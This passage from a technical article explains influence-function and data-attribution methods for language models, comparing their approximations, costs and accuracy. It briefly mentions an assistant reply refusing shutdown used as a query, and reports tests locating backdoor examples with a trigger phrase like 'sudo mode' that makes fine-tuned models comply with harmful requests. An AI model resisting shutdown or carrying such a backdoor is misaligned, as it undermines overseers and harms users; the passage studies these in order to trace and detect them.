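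The same correction helps with language models, where the gradient of a text is a sum over all its tokens but K-FAC's simple formula applies to only one. The curvature would grow in proportion to the number of tokens, $T$, if their gradients were independent, and to $T^2$ if they were identical. For a sequence of 512 tokens, the two cases differ by a factor of 512. The actual growth probably varies by direction, because grammatical roles may change from word to word while the topic stays the same throughout. EK-FAC finds its directions as if the tokens were independent, then measures the curvature along each one with the full summed gradients. The measured values are right on average, though the method still ignores any correlation between directions.

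EK-FAC stores the two sets of eigenvectors and the table of curvatures. For the 1,000 by 1,000 layer, that is 3 million numbers, or three times the number of weights. The ratio is higher for layers that are far from square. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the layers that expand the signal have 3,584 inputs and 18,944 outputs, so the ratio is about 6.5. Grosse and colleagues split each of the matrices $A$ and $S$ into two smaller blocks to fit their 52-billion-parameter model into memory. This halved the storage for these matrices but slightly reduced accuracy.

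Sindlinger and colleagues doubt that the correction is worth the extra pass over the data it requires. In their small models, the rankings computed with and without the correction had correlations of at least 0.97, so they used plain K-FAC.

### Choosing which texts to score

EK-FAC makes the inverse so quick to compute that calculating the gradients of the training texts becomes the largest part of the computation. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce it.

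The researchers' first approach was to compute gradients only for texts that share words with the query. They ranked texts with a variant of BM25, a standard search formula that gives more weight to rarer words. In a corpus of a million documents, a word that occurs in 100 of them has a weight of 9.2, about 13 times the weight of a word that occurs in half of them (0.7). For each query, they computed influence scores only for the 10,000 highest-ranking texts.

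Filtering candidates by shared words seriously biases the study of generalisation, because it removes the texts that would show a model learning from something related in meaning but worded differently. It also makes queries hard to compare, since two queries may have different influential texts only because the filter selected different candidates. The filter is well suited to finding memorised passages, though, because a search for shared words will probably find any near copy of the output in the corpus.

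Bao and colleagues instead select candidates that are similar in meaning to the query. This approach includes paraphrases, but it could still exclude a text that shares only a method with the query, such as a page of arithmetic about different objects.

The alternative is to score a large, unfiltered random sample for many queries at once. The gradient of a training text does not depend on the query, so one can compute it once, multiply it by the vectors $v_q$ of all the queries, and discard it. Grosse and colleagues call this query batching. But each $v_q$ is as large as the part of the model under study, so only a handful fit in memory. Keeping them on disk does not help, because loading a gradient takes longer than computing it.

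They therefore compressed each query's matrix for a layer to rank 32, writing it as a sum of 32 matrices, each the product of one column and one row. For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000, this takes 64,000 numbers instead of a million. For the Qwen layer described above, the saving is a factor of 94. The compression works partly because queries are short, and before the curvature correction, the rank of a query's gradient cannot exceed its number of tokens. The correction can raise the rank, but on the 52-billion-parameter model the scores from compressed and full gradients were still almost identical. With this compression, they could score hundreds of queries in a single scan of the training data.

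Sindlinger and colleagues got a less reassuring result when they compared rank-32 query batching with two versions of K-FAC that compress the training gradients instead. The rank correlations between the scores were only 0.20 to 0.75. They used only 16 query pairs for each grammatical phenomenon, and the test does not isolate the effect of rank-32 compression, because the other versions make approximations of their own. They also scored the difference between two nearly identical sentences, such as a grammatical one and an ungrammatical one. Most of the influence cancels out in that difference, so small errors probably matter more than they would for a single reply.

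To estimate how large an unfiltered sample must be, Grosse and colleagues fitted a curve to the highest scores from a scan. They used it to estimate how many random texts would yield ten as influential as the ten best from the word filter. For most queries, this was about 5 million. In most of their later experiments, they scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens. Ten million such sequences contain about 5 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the Olmo 3 pretraining mix.

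### What the 2023 calculation left out

Grosse and colleagues left out many of the model's parameters as well as most of the corpus. A Transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately. They computed scores only for the MLP weights and treated all other parameters as fixed. The MLP layers hold most of the parameters, and earlier research had located factual knowledge there. Bao and colleagues later measured both kinds of layer and found that the MLP weights contributed proportionally more to the influence. Still, the 2023 scores leave out influence that passes through attention. This could matter for behaviour that depends on copying or on relating distant parts of a text, since the induction heads described earlier are part of attention.

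The third omission was fine-tuning. Many of the queries were replies from a fine-tuned assistant, including the refusal to be shut down, but the calculation used pretrained models that were smaller than the one behind the assistant. The scores therefore concern which pretraining texts led to such a reply being among those the model could produce before fine-tuning, and they cannot explain why the fine-tuned assistant gave that reply rather than another.

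Bao and colleagues extended the method to cover both pretraining and fine-tuning. They assume that fine-tuning leaves the parameters close to their pretrained values, and represent this with a penalty on the distance between the two. Changing the weight of a pretraining text shifts the pretrained parameters and, through the penalty, the fine-tuned parameters too. The resulting score contains an inverse curvature matrix for each stage, and Bao and colleagues approximate both matrices with EK-FAC. The assumption that the parameters stay close is easier to defend for a light round of instruction training than for long fine-tuning that changes the model substantially.

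### Scores for layers and tokens

Treating the layers as independent has a useful side effect. Once the curvature matrix consists of separate blocks, a text's score is a sum with one term per layer. The text's gradient is in turn a sum over its tokens, so the score splits further:

$$\text{score}(z)\;\approx\;\frac1N\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\,\nabla_\ell\,\ell_q^{\top}\,(\hat G_\ell+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla_\ell\,\mathcal{L}_t(z)$$

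Here $\nabla_\ell$ is the part of a gradient for layer $\ell$, $\hat G_\ell$ is the approximate curvature block, and $\nabla_\ell\,\mathcal{L}_t(z)$ is the contribution to the text's gradient from the layer's activity at token $t$. This gives a number for each layer and token. Adding these up over layers gives a heat map of the text, and adding them up over tokens shows which parts of the network the text would change.

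The heat maps are easy to misread because the colour often appears one word too early. This happens because the model predicts each token at the position of the preceding one. For example, if a text influences the query about the first US president because it contains "President George Washington", the map tends to highlight "President", where the model was predicting "George".

A more serious problem is that a token's score does not measure what would happen if that token were missing. In the middle of the network, each token's position carries information from all the tokens before it, and the gradient there depends on later predictions. If the network gathers the content of a sentence at the full stop, the full stop may get a large score even though the influence comes from the words before it. Grosse and colleagues also learned little from the sign of individual tokens' scores. They recommend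 using the maps only to find the part of a text that matters.

"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" also calculates how the score would change if one token were erased. The model both reads each token as input and has to predict it as a target. Erasing a token as a target means removing its term from the loss. Erasing it as input means setting the list of numbers that represents it to zero, which the paper describes as not fully satisfying. A single calculation covers all the target tokens by moving the parameters slightly in the direction $v_q$ and recording how the log-probability of each token in the training text changes. For the query "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen", the highest-scoring training text contained the same statement. As one would hope, "water" had the most influence as input and "hydrogen" had the most as a target.

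Grosse and colleagues also used token scores to filter out suspicious results, because texts whose influence came from just a few tokens often seemed irrelevant to the query. They measured how concentrated the influence was by dividing the square root of the sum of the squared token scores by the sum of their absolute values. This ratio is 1 if a single token has all the influence and about 0.04 if 512 tokens share it equally. They marked texts with a ratio above two thirds as spurious and usually left them out of the examples they showed. They do not know whether such texts reflect errors in the algorithm or something real about the model, so the published lists of top texts involve some judgement about which influences are plausible.

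### Compressing the training gradients

Query batching requires all the queries in advance, so adding one later means repeating the scan. Storing the training gradients would avoid repeating it, but a full gradient for a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 15 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and ten million of them would take 150 million gigabytes. Several methods therefore simplify or shrink the gradients.

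The simplest score is gradient similarity, which omits the curvature correction. It is based on the effect of a single training step. A step on text $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(z)$, which lowers the query's loss by about $\eta\,\nabla\ell_q^{\top}\nabla\mathcal{L}(z)$. TracIn, a method from 2020, adds up these products over the steps that used the text, with gradients from checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). It can therefore detect a text that mattered early in training but no longer does, which a calculation on the final model cannot. Sindlinger and colleagues used only the final checkpoint, so they lost this advantage.

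TRAK (2023) shrinks each gradient by multiplying it by a large random matrix. Random projections roughly preserve the dot products between vectors, so a few thousand numbers can replace billions. The curvature matrix also becomes small enough to invert directly. However, the projection itself is computationally demanding. Choe and colleagues calculate that reducing each gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model to about 4,000 numbers would require a 128-terabyte matrix. TRAK uses specialised GPU code to avoid storing this matrix, but it still has to compute each full gradient before projecting it.

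Choe and colleagues introduced LoGra, which compresses gradients without needing the huge matrix or the full gradient. Like K-FAC, it relies on the fact that a layer's gradient is a sum of products of inputs and output gradients. LoGra projects the inputs and the output gradients separately, then multiplies the shortened vectors together. For the 1,000-by-1,000 layer, it might shorten each input and each output gradient to 64 numbers, giving a compressed gradient with 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries. The two projection matrices have 128,000 entries in total, while projecting the full gradient to the same size would need a single matrix with 4.1 billion. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the projection matrices shrink from 128 terabytes to about 1 gigabyte.

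Whether so much compression preserves what matters is disputed. Grosse and colleagues suspected that it might not, because the inverse curvature matrix scales up the flat directions until most directions count about equally, which leaves no small set to keep. The answer from Choe and colleagues is that damping has already suppressed the flat directions. In a direction with curvature $\lambda_i$, damping multiplies the contribution to the score by

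$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda}$$

This factor is close to 1 where the curvature is much larger than $\lambda$ and close to 0 where it is much smaller. Projecting onto the directions of highest curvature replaces this gradual transition with a sharp cutoff. One version of LoGra does this by keeping the leading eigenvectors of the K-FAC factors.

The argument is reasonable, but it depends on how much damping was justified. In the earlier example with two parameters, text B ranked first, and its whole gradient was in the flatter direction. A projection that kept only the steeper direction would give B a score of zero. The argument also supports random projection less directly, because random projection mixes all directions and does not remove the flat ones in particular.

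Sindlinger and colleagues describe TrackStar as combining a two-sided random projection with a different estimate of curvature. This estimate averages the products of the compressed gradients themselves, using the actual next tokens, so it relies on the empirical Fisher matrix that K-FAC avoids. TrackStar also mixes in a second matrix, built from the queries' gradients. If all the queries have the same form, such as "X is the capital of Y", their gradients will share some directions. The mixture assigns those directions a high curvature, so multiplying by its inverse reduces their weight. This should help to distinguish a text about Warsaw from one that merely contains a similar sentence.

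| Method | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | The gradients of the final model | All curvature |
| TracIn | Gradients from several points in training | All curvature |
| TRAK | Approximate dot products, with curvature in the compressed space | Most detail of each gradient |
| LoGra | A small projection of each layer's inputs and output gradients, with curvature | Everything outside that projection |
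| TrackStar | A similar projection, with curvature from both texts and queries | The length of each gradient, as well as detail |

### What normalisation changes

TrackStar divides each gradient by its own length after the curvature correction, so the score is the cosine of the angle between the text's gradient and the query's. This discards the gradients' lengths and keeps every score between −1 and 1. Sindlinger and colleagues did the same for every method they compared, to limit the effect of outliers.

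However, normalisation favours very short texts. Suppose a long article has a gradient with a component of 5 in the query's direction and 10 in other directions, because most of the article concerns something else. A short fragment has components of 1 and 0.5. The article's influence on the query would be five times the fragment's, but its cosine is 0.45 and the fragment's is 0.89, so the fragment ranks first.

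Sindlinger and colleagues saw this in their tests of factual knowledge. Among the ten highest-ranking sentences for each fact, 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Most of these fragments contained a correct name but no information about the fact. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these results to the normalisation. The problem should be smaller when all texts have the same length, as in the 512-token sequences that Grosse and colleagues used.

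Normalised scores are not measured in nats, so they are better suited to finding relevant texts than to judging whether a few texts or thousands influenced a reply.

### Software and cost

Several open libraries now implement these methods. Kronfluence provides K-FAC and EK-FAC for ordinary models built in PyTorch, the most common software for training neural networks. Choe and colleagues released LogIX with LoGra to store compressed gradients for reuse. They report that LoGra scored texts up to 6,500 times faster than EK-FAC on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a dataset of a billion tokens, with a fifth of the GPU memory. Much of that gain presumably comes from reading stored gradients instead of recomputing them, as EK-FAC does.

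Bergson, from the research group EleutherAI, can either store gradients for later queries or stream through the training texts and save only their scores for queries chosen in advance. Streaming takes little storage and needs no compression. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested how large a model each library could handle on one machine with eight A100 GPUs. Bergson handled up to 72 billion parameters with gradient similarity but only 14 billion with EK-FAC, because of the memory that the curvature factors require. Kronfluence handled up to 32 billion with gradient similarity and 14 billion with EK-FAC.

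In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a newer library that has run EK-FAC on a model with 110 billion parameters. They link to a public repository but promise the official release only once their paper is accepted. Part of the library's speed comes from choosing how to store a layer's gradient, which adds no approximation. It keeps the gradient either as a full matrix or as each token's separate inputs and output gradients, whichever is more efficient for the operation. For the layer of 1,000 by 1,000, the separate form takes less space for texts of fewer than 500 tokens. For the wide Qwen layer, the limit is about 3,000 tokens.

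The table shows how many 512-token sequences per second each library scored with EK-FAC on four H200 GPUs, for Qwen models of different sizes. A dash means the library ran out of memory.

| Library | Curvature factors | 0.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion | 110 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dattri-LLM | Compressed | 337 | 83.9 | 16.1 | 5.6 |
| LogIX | Compressed | 49.9 | 24.2 | 6.9 | – |
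| Kronfluence | Full size | 8.3 | – | – | – |
| Bergson | Full size | 2.9 | 0.5 | – | – |

These figures make the differences look larger than they are. dattri-LLM and LogIX compressed each side of a layer to 64 numbers, while Kronfluence and Bergson did the full calculation, so only the first two rows are directly comparable. Each run also scored just 512 sequences, and the time includes fitting the curvature factors. In a scan of millions of texts, that fixed time would be a very small share of the total, and the libraries with full-size factors would compare considerably better with the others.

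Storage remains a constraint even with compression. The method applies to 196 layers of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. At 4,096 numbers per layer, each text needs about 1.6 megabytes, and ten million texts need 16 terabytes. Storing gradients makes sense when new queries keep arriving, but researchers with a fixed list of queries can score each text as they compute its gradient.

Quirke and colleagues advise researchers to use a more exact method than influence functions if they can run one. MAGIC differentiates through every step of the training run, and SOURCE approximates this by dividing the run into a few segments. Both require checkpoints from training, which the developers of models such as Llama and Qwen do not release, so outsiders can apply these methods to those models only for fine-tuning they do themselves. Influence functions need only the final model and the texts to be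 scored.

Most researchers still cannot score an entire pretraining corpus. At 16.1 sequences per second, the four GPUs would need about a week to score 10 million sequences with the 32-billion-parameter model. The whole Olmo 3 mix would take them about 23 years. On 1,024 GPUs it would take roughly a month if the speed scaled perfectly, about two thirds as long as pretraining took. Most studies therefore score a sample. Sindlinger and colleagues drew 5 million sentences for each setting, and they estimate that repeating all their reported experiments, including training their small models, would take about 730 GPU-hours.

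## How well the scores predict the effect of retraining

An influence score for a language model can be wrong in two ways. EK-FAC may poorly estimate the PBRF, which measures how the finished model would change if it were fitted slightly more to one text. The PBRF may also differ from the effect of changing the training data and retraining the model. Researchers can check scores against the PBRF on fairly large models because this takes only a little extra training. Checking them against retraining can take thousands of complete runs, and most of the evidence from such checks comes from small networks or from fine-tuning.

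### Accuracy of the approximation

Grosse and colleagues tested how well EK-FAC scores predict changes under the PBRF, using several small datasets and a language model with 810 million parameters. They correlated the scores with the changes for 500 training points and 10 measurements (the quantities whose change the scores predict). EK-FAC was about as accurate as the iterative solver LiSSA and more accurate than gradient similarity. It also computed the inverse-Hessian-vector product orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA. The 52-billion-parameter model in the same study is 64 times larger than the language model in this test, so relying on its scores means assuming that EK-FAC is similarly accurate at that size.

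A correlation over 500 points is also weak evidence about the top of a ranking. In a scan of 10 million sequences, some of the ten highest scores will be high because of approximation error, since selecting the highest scores also selects for large overestimates.

Bao and colleagues measured how much accuracy EK-FAC loses in a tiny language model, with about 1.6 million parameters in its MLP and attention layers. They scored 500 candidate texts for each of ten queries and compared the rankings with those from conjugate gradient, a slower iterative solver whose results they treated as correct.

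| Method | Rank correlation with conjugate gradient | One-off preparation | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradient | – | none | 15 minutes |
| LiSSA | 0.52 | none | 75 minutes |
| EK-FAC | 0.61 | 70 minutes | 3.6 seconds |
| EK-FAC, MLP layers only | 0.52 | 68 minutes | 2.6 seconds |
| Gradient similarity | 0.22 | none | 5.8 seconds |
| TRAK | 0.01 | 18.6 hours | 0.05 seconds |

EK-FAC takes less total time than conjugate gradient for five or more queries. It is clearly the best of the low-compute methods here, but its correlation of 0.61 is only moderate, and the model was small enough for conjugate gradient to work. Leaving out the attention layers, as Grosse and colleagues did in 2023, lowered the correlation to 0.52.

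### The leave-one-out effect as a yardstick

Researchers questioned whether influence scores predict the effect of retraining before the work on large models began. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that influence estimates could disagree with leave-one-out retraining. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, summarise this work as finding that the agreement depended on the network's depth, on regularisation (a penalty that keeps the parameters small) and on the choice of query. Epifano and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, attribute part of the disagreement to the design of the evaluation.

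The reply from Bae and colleagues goes further: the scores estimate the PBRF, so the leave-one-out effect is the wrong yardstick.

Whether it is enough for EK-FAC to match the PBRF depends on what the scores are used for. Finding mislabelled examples only requires a ranking that puts faulty data near the top, and the PBRF did well at that. A researcher who asks which texts would strengthen a finished model's answer is asking about small changes to that model. But a developer who wants to know whether deleting certain documents would stop a behaviour is asking about retraining, as is a publisher who wants payment in proportion to what its articles contributed. For these two, matching the PBRF helps only if the PBRF also predicts the effect of retraining.

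### Finding the examples behind a behaviour

Many people only want the scores to find the training examples that caused a behaviour, which is a less exact goal than predicting the PBRF or the leave-one-out effect. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested this on two chat models with about 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral. They fine-tuned the models on small datasets where they clearly expected certain examples to matter, and checked whether those examples ranked highest. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the rest fixed.

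They tried gradient similarity, LiSSA and DataInf (another approximation of the inverse Hessian), but not EK-FAC. They compared these three methods with representation similarity, which ranks examples by how closely the model's internal activations for them resemble those for the query.

One task was to find 20 harmful examples mixed in with harmless ones. In another, the top-ranked example had to belong to the same class as the query, such as the same emotion or the same type of arithmetic problem. In the last, it had to contain the same backdoor as the query, which is a phrase such as "sudo mode" that makes a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests. The table shows how often the top-ranked example was of the right kind. Each range covers the two models, and the ranges in the middle column also cover the three influence methods.

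| Task | Influence methods | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 20 of 40 | 83–95% | 98–100% |
| Harmful examples, 20 of 250 | 0.1–21% | 96–98% |
| Emotions, 5 classes | 27–44% | 89–92% |
| Grammatical changes, 10 classes | 14–54% | 100% |
| Arithmetic, 10 classes | 94–99% | 100% |
| Backdoors, 1 phrase | 72–82% | 100% |
| Backdoors, 5 phrases | 16–43% | 96–100% |

Expectations about which examples matter can be mistaken, but the fine-tuning results are good evidence that the harmful ones did. Llama 2 complied with 0.5% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone, and with 90% when the mixture included 20 harmful examples, so those 20 caused the change as a group. The mixture also had 230 harmless examples, so a random guess at a harmful one would be right 8% of the time. All three influence methods did worse than that on Llama 2. The argument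 about what the scores should be compared with does not excuse this result, because the test did not require an exact leave-one-out effect.

For a request about insider trading, DataInf ranked an answer about recycling paper highest, and both answers are numbered lists. A long harmful reply consists mostly of ordinary prose and formatting, while its first few words largely determine whether the model refuses. A score based on the log-probability of the whole reply may therefore favour examples that teach the reply's form. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kowal and colleagues, which similarly found that scores based on the loss pick out texts related to generic concepts in the query instead of the trait under study.

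Representation similarity also had weaknesses. When 20 of 250 examples were harmful, its top 20 contained only 51% of them for Llama 2 and 16% for Mistral. Because it measures resemblance, it would also rank a similar example highly even if that example had no effect on the model. Li and colleagues tested some of the selections by combining the top examples from each method into smaller datasets and fine-tuning new models on them. For emotions and grammar, the sets chosen by representation similarity produced more accurate models. For arithmetic, every method did about as well as the full data.

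### Three proposed causes

Li and colleagues attribute part of the failure to damping. They argue that the Hessian of a large model has low rank (the loss is flat in most directions), so adding $\lambda$ to every curvature makes the inverse almost the same in all directions and reduces the scores to gradient similarity.

This conclusion does not follow from low rank alone. In a direction with curvature $h$, the damped inverse is $1/(h+\lambda)$, which is close to $1/\lambda$ only if $h$ is much smaller than $\lambda$. With the Gauss-Newton Hessian, the gradients of the training texts lie entirely in directions with some curvature, so the flat directions hardly matter for ranking the texts. Li and colleagues also base their illustration on simulated random matrices rather than the Hessian of a language model.

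Their results support the claim better than the theorem does. LiSSA and gradient similarity had nearly identical accuracy in most of the tests, so the curvature correction evidently did little. Bao and colleagues likewise found that influence scores with a damping of 10⁻⁴ did little better than gradient similarity at finding the sentences from which a model had learned facts. At 10⁻⁶ and below, however, the version that covers both pretraining and fine-tuning outperformed every baseline. Some of the failure may therefore come from the settings, and a well-tuned EK-FAC might have done better on the same tasks.

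The next proposed cause is uncertain convergence. Li and colleagues computed scores at several points during fine-tuning. The accuracy of the influence methods stayed low and unstable, while representation similarity stayed accurate. The PBRF removes the formal requirement that training has reached a minimum, but it doesn't make rankings stable from one checkpoint to the next. For a list of top texts from a single checkpoint, this instability is probably a bigger concern than the formal requirement.

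They consider the most fundamental cause to be that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which need not correspond to changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful data and on harmless data each moved Llama 2's parameters by a distance of 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model comply. This objection misdescribes the score, which multiplies the shift in the parameters by the gradient of the query and so depends on the shift's direction as well as its length. Two shifts of equal length can have opposite effects on a reply, and their scores would then have opposite signs. A separate problem is that a straight-line estimate is unlikely to be accurate for a change as large as a jump from 0.5% to 90%.

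### Randomness between training runs

Even a perfect method could not predict the exact result of a single retraining run, because two runs on identical data produce different models. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected error of a prediction into two parts. Let $f$ be the outcome of a training run, such as the log-probability of a reply, and let $\hat f$ be the prediction. Then

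$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(f)$$

where the averages are over training runs. A better method can reduce the first term. The second is the variation between runs on the same data, and no attribution method can reduce it.

For a single document, this variation between runs is usually far larger than the effect of deleting the document. Suppose the deletion lowers a reply's log-probability by 0.001 nats, while the log-probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. Measuring the effect with a standard error of half its size would take about 80,000 runs with the document and 80,000 without it. If a thousand documents each had the same effect and the effects added up, deleting them all would lower the log-probability by 1 nat, and one pair of runs would probably be enough to detect it.

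Hong and colleagues report that this kind of randomness accounts for much of the apparent error in leave-one-out tests. Deleting one document at a time also fails to show the effect of interchangeable documents, such as the ten thousand copies of a speech in the earlier example.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues account for the randomness of training with distributional training data attribution, which aims to predict how the whole distribution of outputs over possible training runs depends on the dataset. This can reveal effects that an average would hide. Suppose that without a certain text every run gives an answer a probability of 50%, and that with it half the runs give 10% and the other half 90%. The average is the same, but the text has made the outcome much less predictable. They report finding training examples that drastically change a distribution without necessarily moving its mean.

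### The linear datamodelling score

It is more practical to remove many texts at once. The linear datamodelling score (LDS) measures how well an attribution method predicts the results of training on different subsets of the data. The evaluator draws random subsets, trains a model on each and records the outcome for a query. The attribution method predicts each outcome by adding the scores of the texts in the subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predictions and the outcomes, usually averaged over many queries.

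Suppose four training texts, A, B, C and D, have influence scores of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3 for a query. The evaluator trains on four subsets of two texts each.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Log-probability after training | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.7 | −2.0 | 1 | 2 |
| A and C | 0.6 | −1.8 | 2 | 1 |
| B and C | 0.3 | −2.6 | 3 | 3 |
| C and D | −0.2 | −3.1 | 4 | 4 |

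Two of the ranks are off by one, so the squared differences add up to 2. The rank correlation for $n$ subsets is 1 minus six times this sum divided by $n(n^2-1)$, which here is $1-12/60=0.8$. A perfect ranking would score 1, and random guesses would score about 0.

The LDS measures only how well a method predicts the order of the effects, so a method can have a high LDS even if all its predictions are ten times too large. A high LDS also doesn't guarantee that the ten highest-ranking texts are the most influential, because the subsets are random and most of the texts in them may have little to do with the query. Results from different studies are hard to compare because the LDS depends on how much data the evaluator removes and how many runs they average.

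Hong and colleagues used the LDS to test whether a better approximation of the Hessian leads to better predictions of retraining. They trained small networks on 100 subsets of 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each containing half the data. They repeated the training 50 times per subset to average out the randomness, which took about 5,000 runs for each setting. Broadly, the closer a method came to the exact Hessian, the better it predicted the outcomes. The exact Hessian and the full Gauss-Newton Hessian generally did best, followed by the Gauss-Newton Hessian with independent layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. All of them did worse in deeper networks.

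In their tests of training length and depth, dropping the eigenvalue correction, which turns EK-FAC into K-FAC, accounted for 41–65% of the total approximation error. Sindlinger and colleagues report that the correction did not clearly improve attribution in their small language models, but they tested whether the scores recover relevant training examples, not how well the scores predict the results of retraining.

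A small error in the matrix could still lower the LDS considerably. After ten passes through the data, replacing the exact Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian accounted for 3.5% of the approximation error but 72% of the fall in LDS. After 1,000 passes it accounted for only 5% of the fall, and treating the layers as independent lowered the LDS most. The Gauss-Newton Hessian is the correct matrix for the PBRF, so the result after ten passes shows that a calculation can be correct for the PBRF but predict the effect of retraining much less well than one that uses the exact Hessian. Hong and colleagues warn that their findings may not transfer to Transformers. They also used no damping, whereas almost every study of a language model uses it.

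### Covariance in place of the inverse Hessian

The Bayesian influence functions that Lee and colleagues used need no inverse Hessian, only the losses at many sampled parameter settings near those of the trained model, with a preference for settings where the training loss is low. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* defines the influence of a text on the query's loss as the negative covariance of the two losses. In the sign convention used for scores here, this becomes

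$$\text{score}(z)=\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell_q(\theta),\,\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)\big)$$

so a text scores highly if its loss tends to rise and fall together with that of the query.

A model with one parameter shows how the Hessian enters the covariance. If the average loss over $N$ texts has curvature $h$, the sampled parameter has a variance of $1/(Nh)$, because the samples spread out less when the loss curves more sharply. If the two losses are nearly straight lines over that range, with gradients $g_q$ and $g_z$, their covariance is $g_q g_z/(Nh)$, which is the classical influence score. A penalty that keeps the samples near the trained model adds a constant $\gamma$ to $Nh$, which acts as damping. Where the losses curve noticeably, the covariance also includes effects that the classical formula leaves out.

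On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, this method predicted the effect of retraining as well as EK-FAC did, and both did better than TRAK and gradient similarity. On a fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a very small language model, the method did worse than EK-FAC. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of sampling well in language models. Taking more samples reduces the random error but not any bias in the sampling, and there is no established way to choose settings such as $\gamma$. Some of EK-FAC's errors come instead from its assumptions about the structure of the matrix, so using more data to fit the matrix does not remove them.

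Which method is faster depends on the task. EK-FAC was about five times faster than the Bayesian method in the image experiments. In a test with 400 training sequences and 18 queries, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster on the largest Pythia models, because EK-FAC has to fit its curvature factors before it can score anything. That advantage would disappear in a large scan, because the Bayesian method has to run the model on every text for each sample, and the test used 2,000 samples. EK-FAC needs only one gradient per text for a whole batch of queries. The slides for *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* list the Bayesian method's present limits as about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens, which is about a hundredth of the text in a scan of 10 million sequences.

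The method is better suited to detailed comparisons of a few texts, because it can calculate the influence of every token on every other token at once. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, it linked "She" to the French "elle" and the digit 3 to the word "three".

### Methods that follow the training run

Influence functions see only the finished model. A method that follows the training run can instead estimate what a text did at the step that used it, and what later steps did to that change. In ordinary gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, using text $z$ at step $s$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta_s)$. To a first approximation, each later step $t$ multiplies this displacement by $I-\eta H_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian at that step. After $T$ steps, the reduction in the query's loss is about

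$$\eta\,\nabla\ell_q(\theta_T)^{\top}\Big[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta H_t)\Big]\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta_s)$$

TracIn has no such product, so it ignores what later training does to the change, and it takes both gradients at the same checkpoint.

This approach is called unrolling, and it explains why damping resembles a limit on the length of training. Take a direction with constant curvature $h$, and a text that contributes a gradient of 1 at each of $K$ steps. The contributions add up to

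$$\frac{1-(1-\eta h)^K}{h}$$

For a small enough learning rate, this sum approaches $1/h$ as $K$ grows, the factor in the classical influence formula. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, the sum has almost reached that limit in a direction with a curvature of 1. In a flat direction with a curvature of 0.001, the classical factor is 1,000, but the sum is only 9.95. The model has not trained long enough to move further in that direction, so unrolling needs no damping to keep the factor reasonable.

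*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced SOURCE, which uses a formula of this kind and treats the gradients and curvature as roughly constant within each segment of the run. It can therefore work with a few checkpoints and an EK-FAC approximation for each segment, using a few times as much computation as ordinary influence functions. It can also treat pretraining and fine-tuning as separate segments. Bao and colleagues report that SOURCE outperformed influence functions on BERT and GPT-2, two early language models, but they could not compare it with their own method because they had no access to the code.

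MAGIC avoids this simplification by starting from the query's gradient at the final parameters and working backwards through every update to calculate how the result would have changed if each example had carried more weight. Ilyas and Engstrom also fix the initial parameters and the order of the data, so that the same data always produces the same model. The variance term in the error is then zero, and the aim becomes to predict what this particular run would have produced with different data.

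In tests that removed a random 1% of the training data, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for the best existing method. On Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters that was fine-tuned on example instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97, while EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than random guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of each change well, whereas the EK-FAC and TRAK predictions were of the wrong order of magnitude.

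These results show that a first-order estimate can be very accurate when it is computed exactly. But they are a harsh test of EK-FAC. When the randomness is fixed, part of a deletion's effect is specific to that training run, and a method that uses only the final parameters is unlikely to predict it. Even MAGIC became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%, because the true response is nonlinear.

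MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that a small change in an example's weight must not make the result vary erratically. Many standard training procedures do not meet this condition. One workaround is to treat the model after the first few hundred steps as the starting point, but then the method cannot measure the effect of the data used in those steps.

The larger obstacle is that each MAGIC query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. On CIFAR-10, one query took 15 minutes on a single GPU, and EK-FAC and TRAK were 20 to 100 times slower. But MAGIC's compute grows in proportion to the number of queries, while theirs barely grows. The whole training run for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 cost about $2.75 million, so a single MAGIC query would cost roughly $8 million to $14 million.

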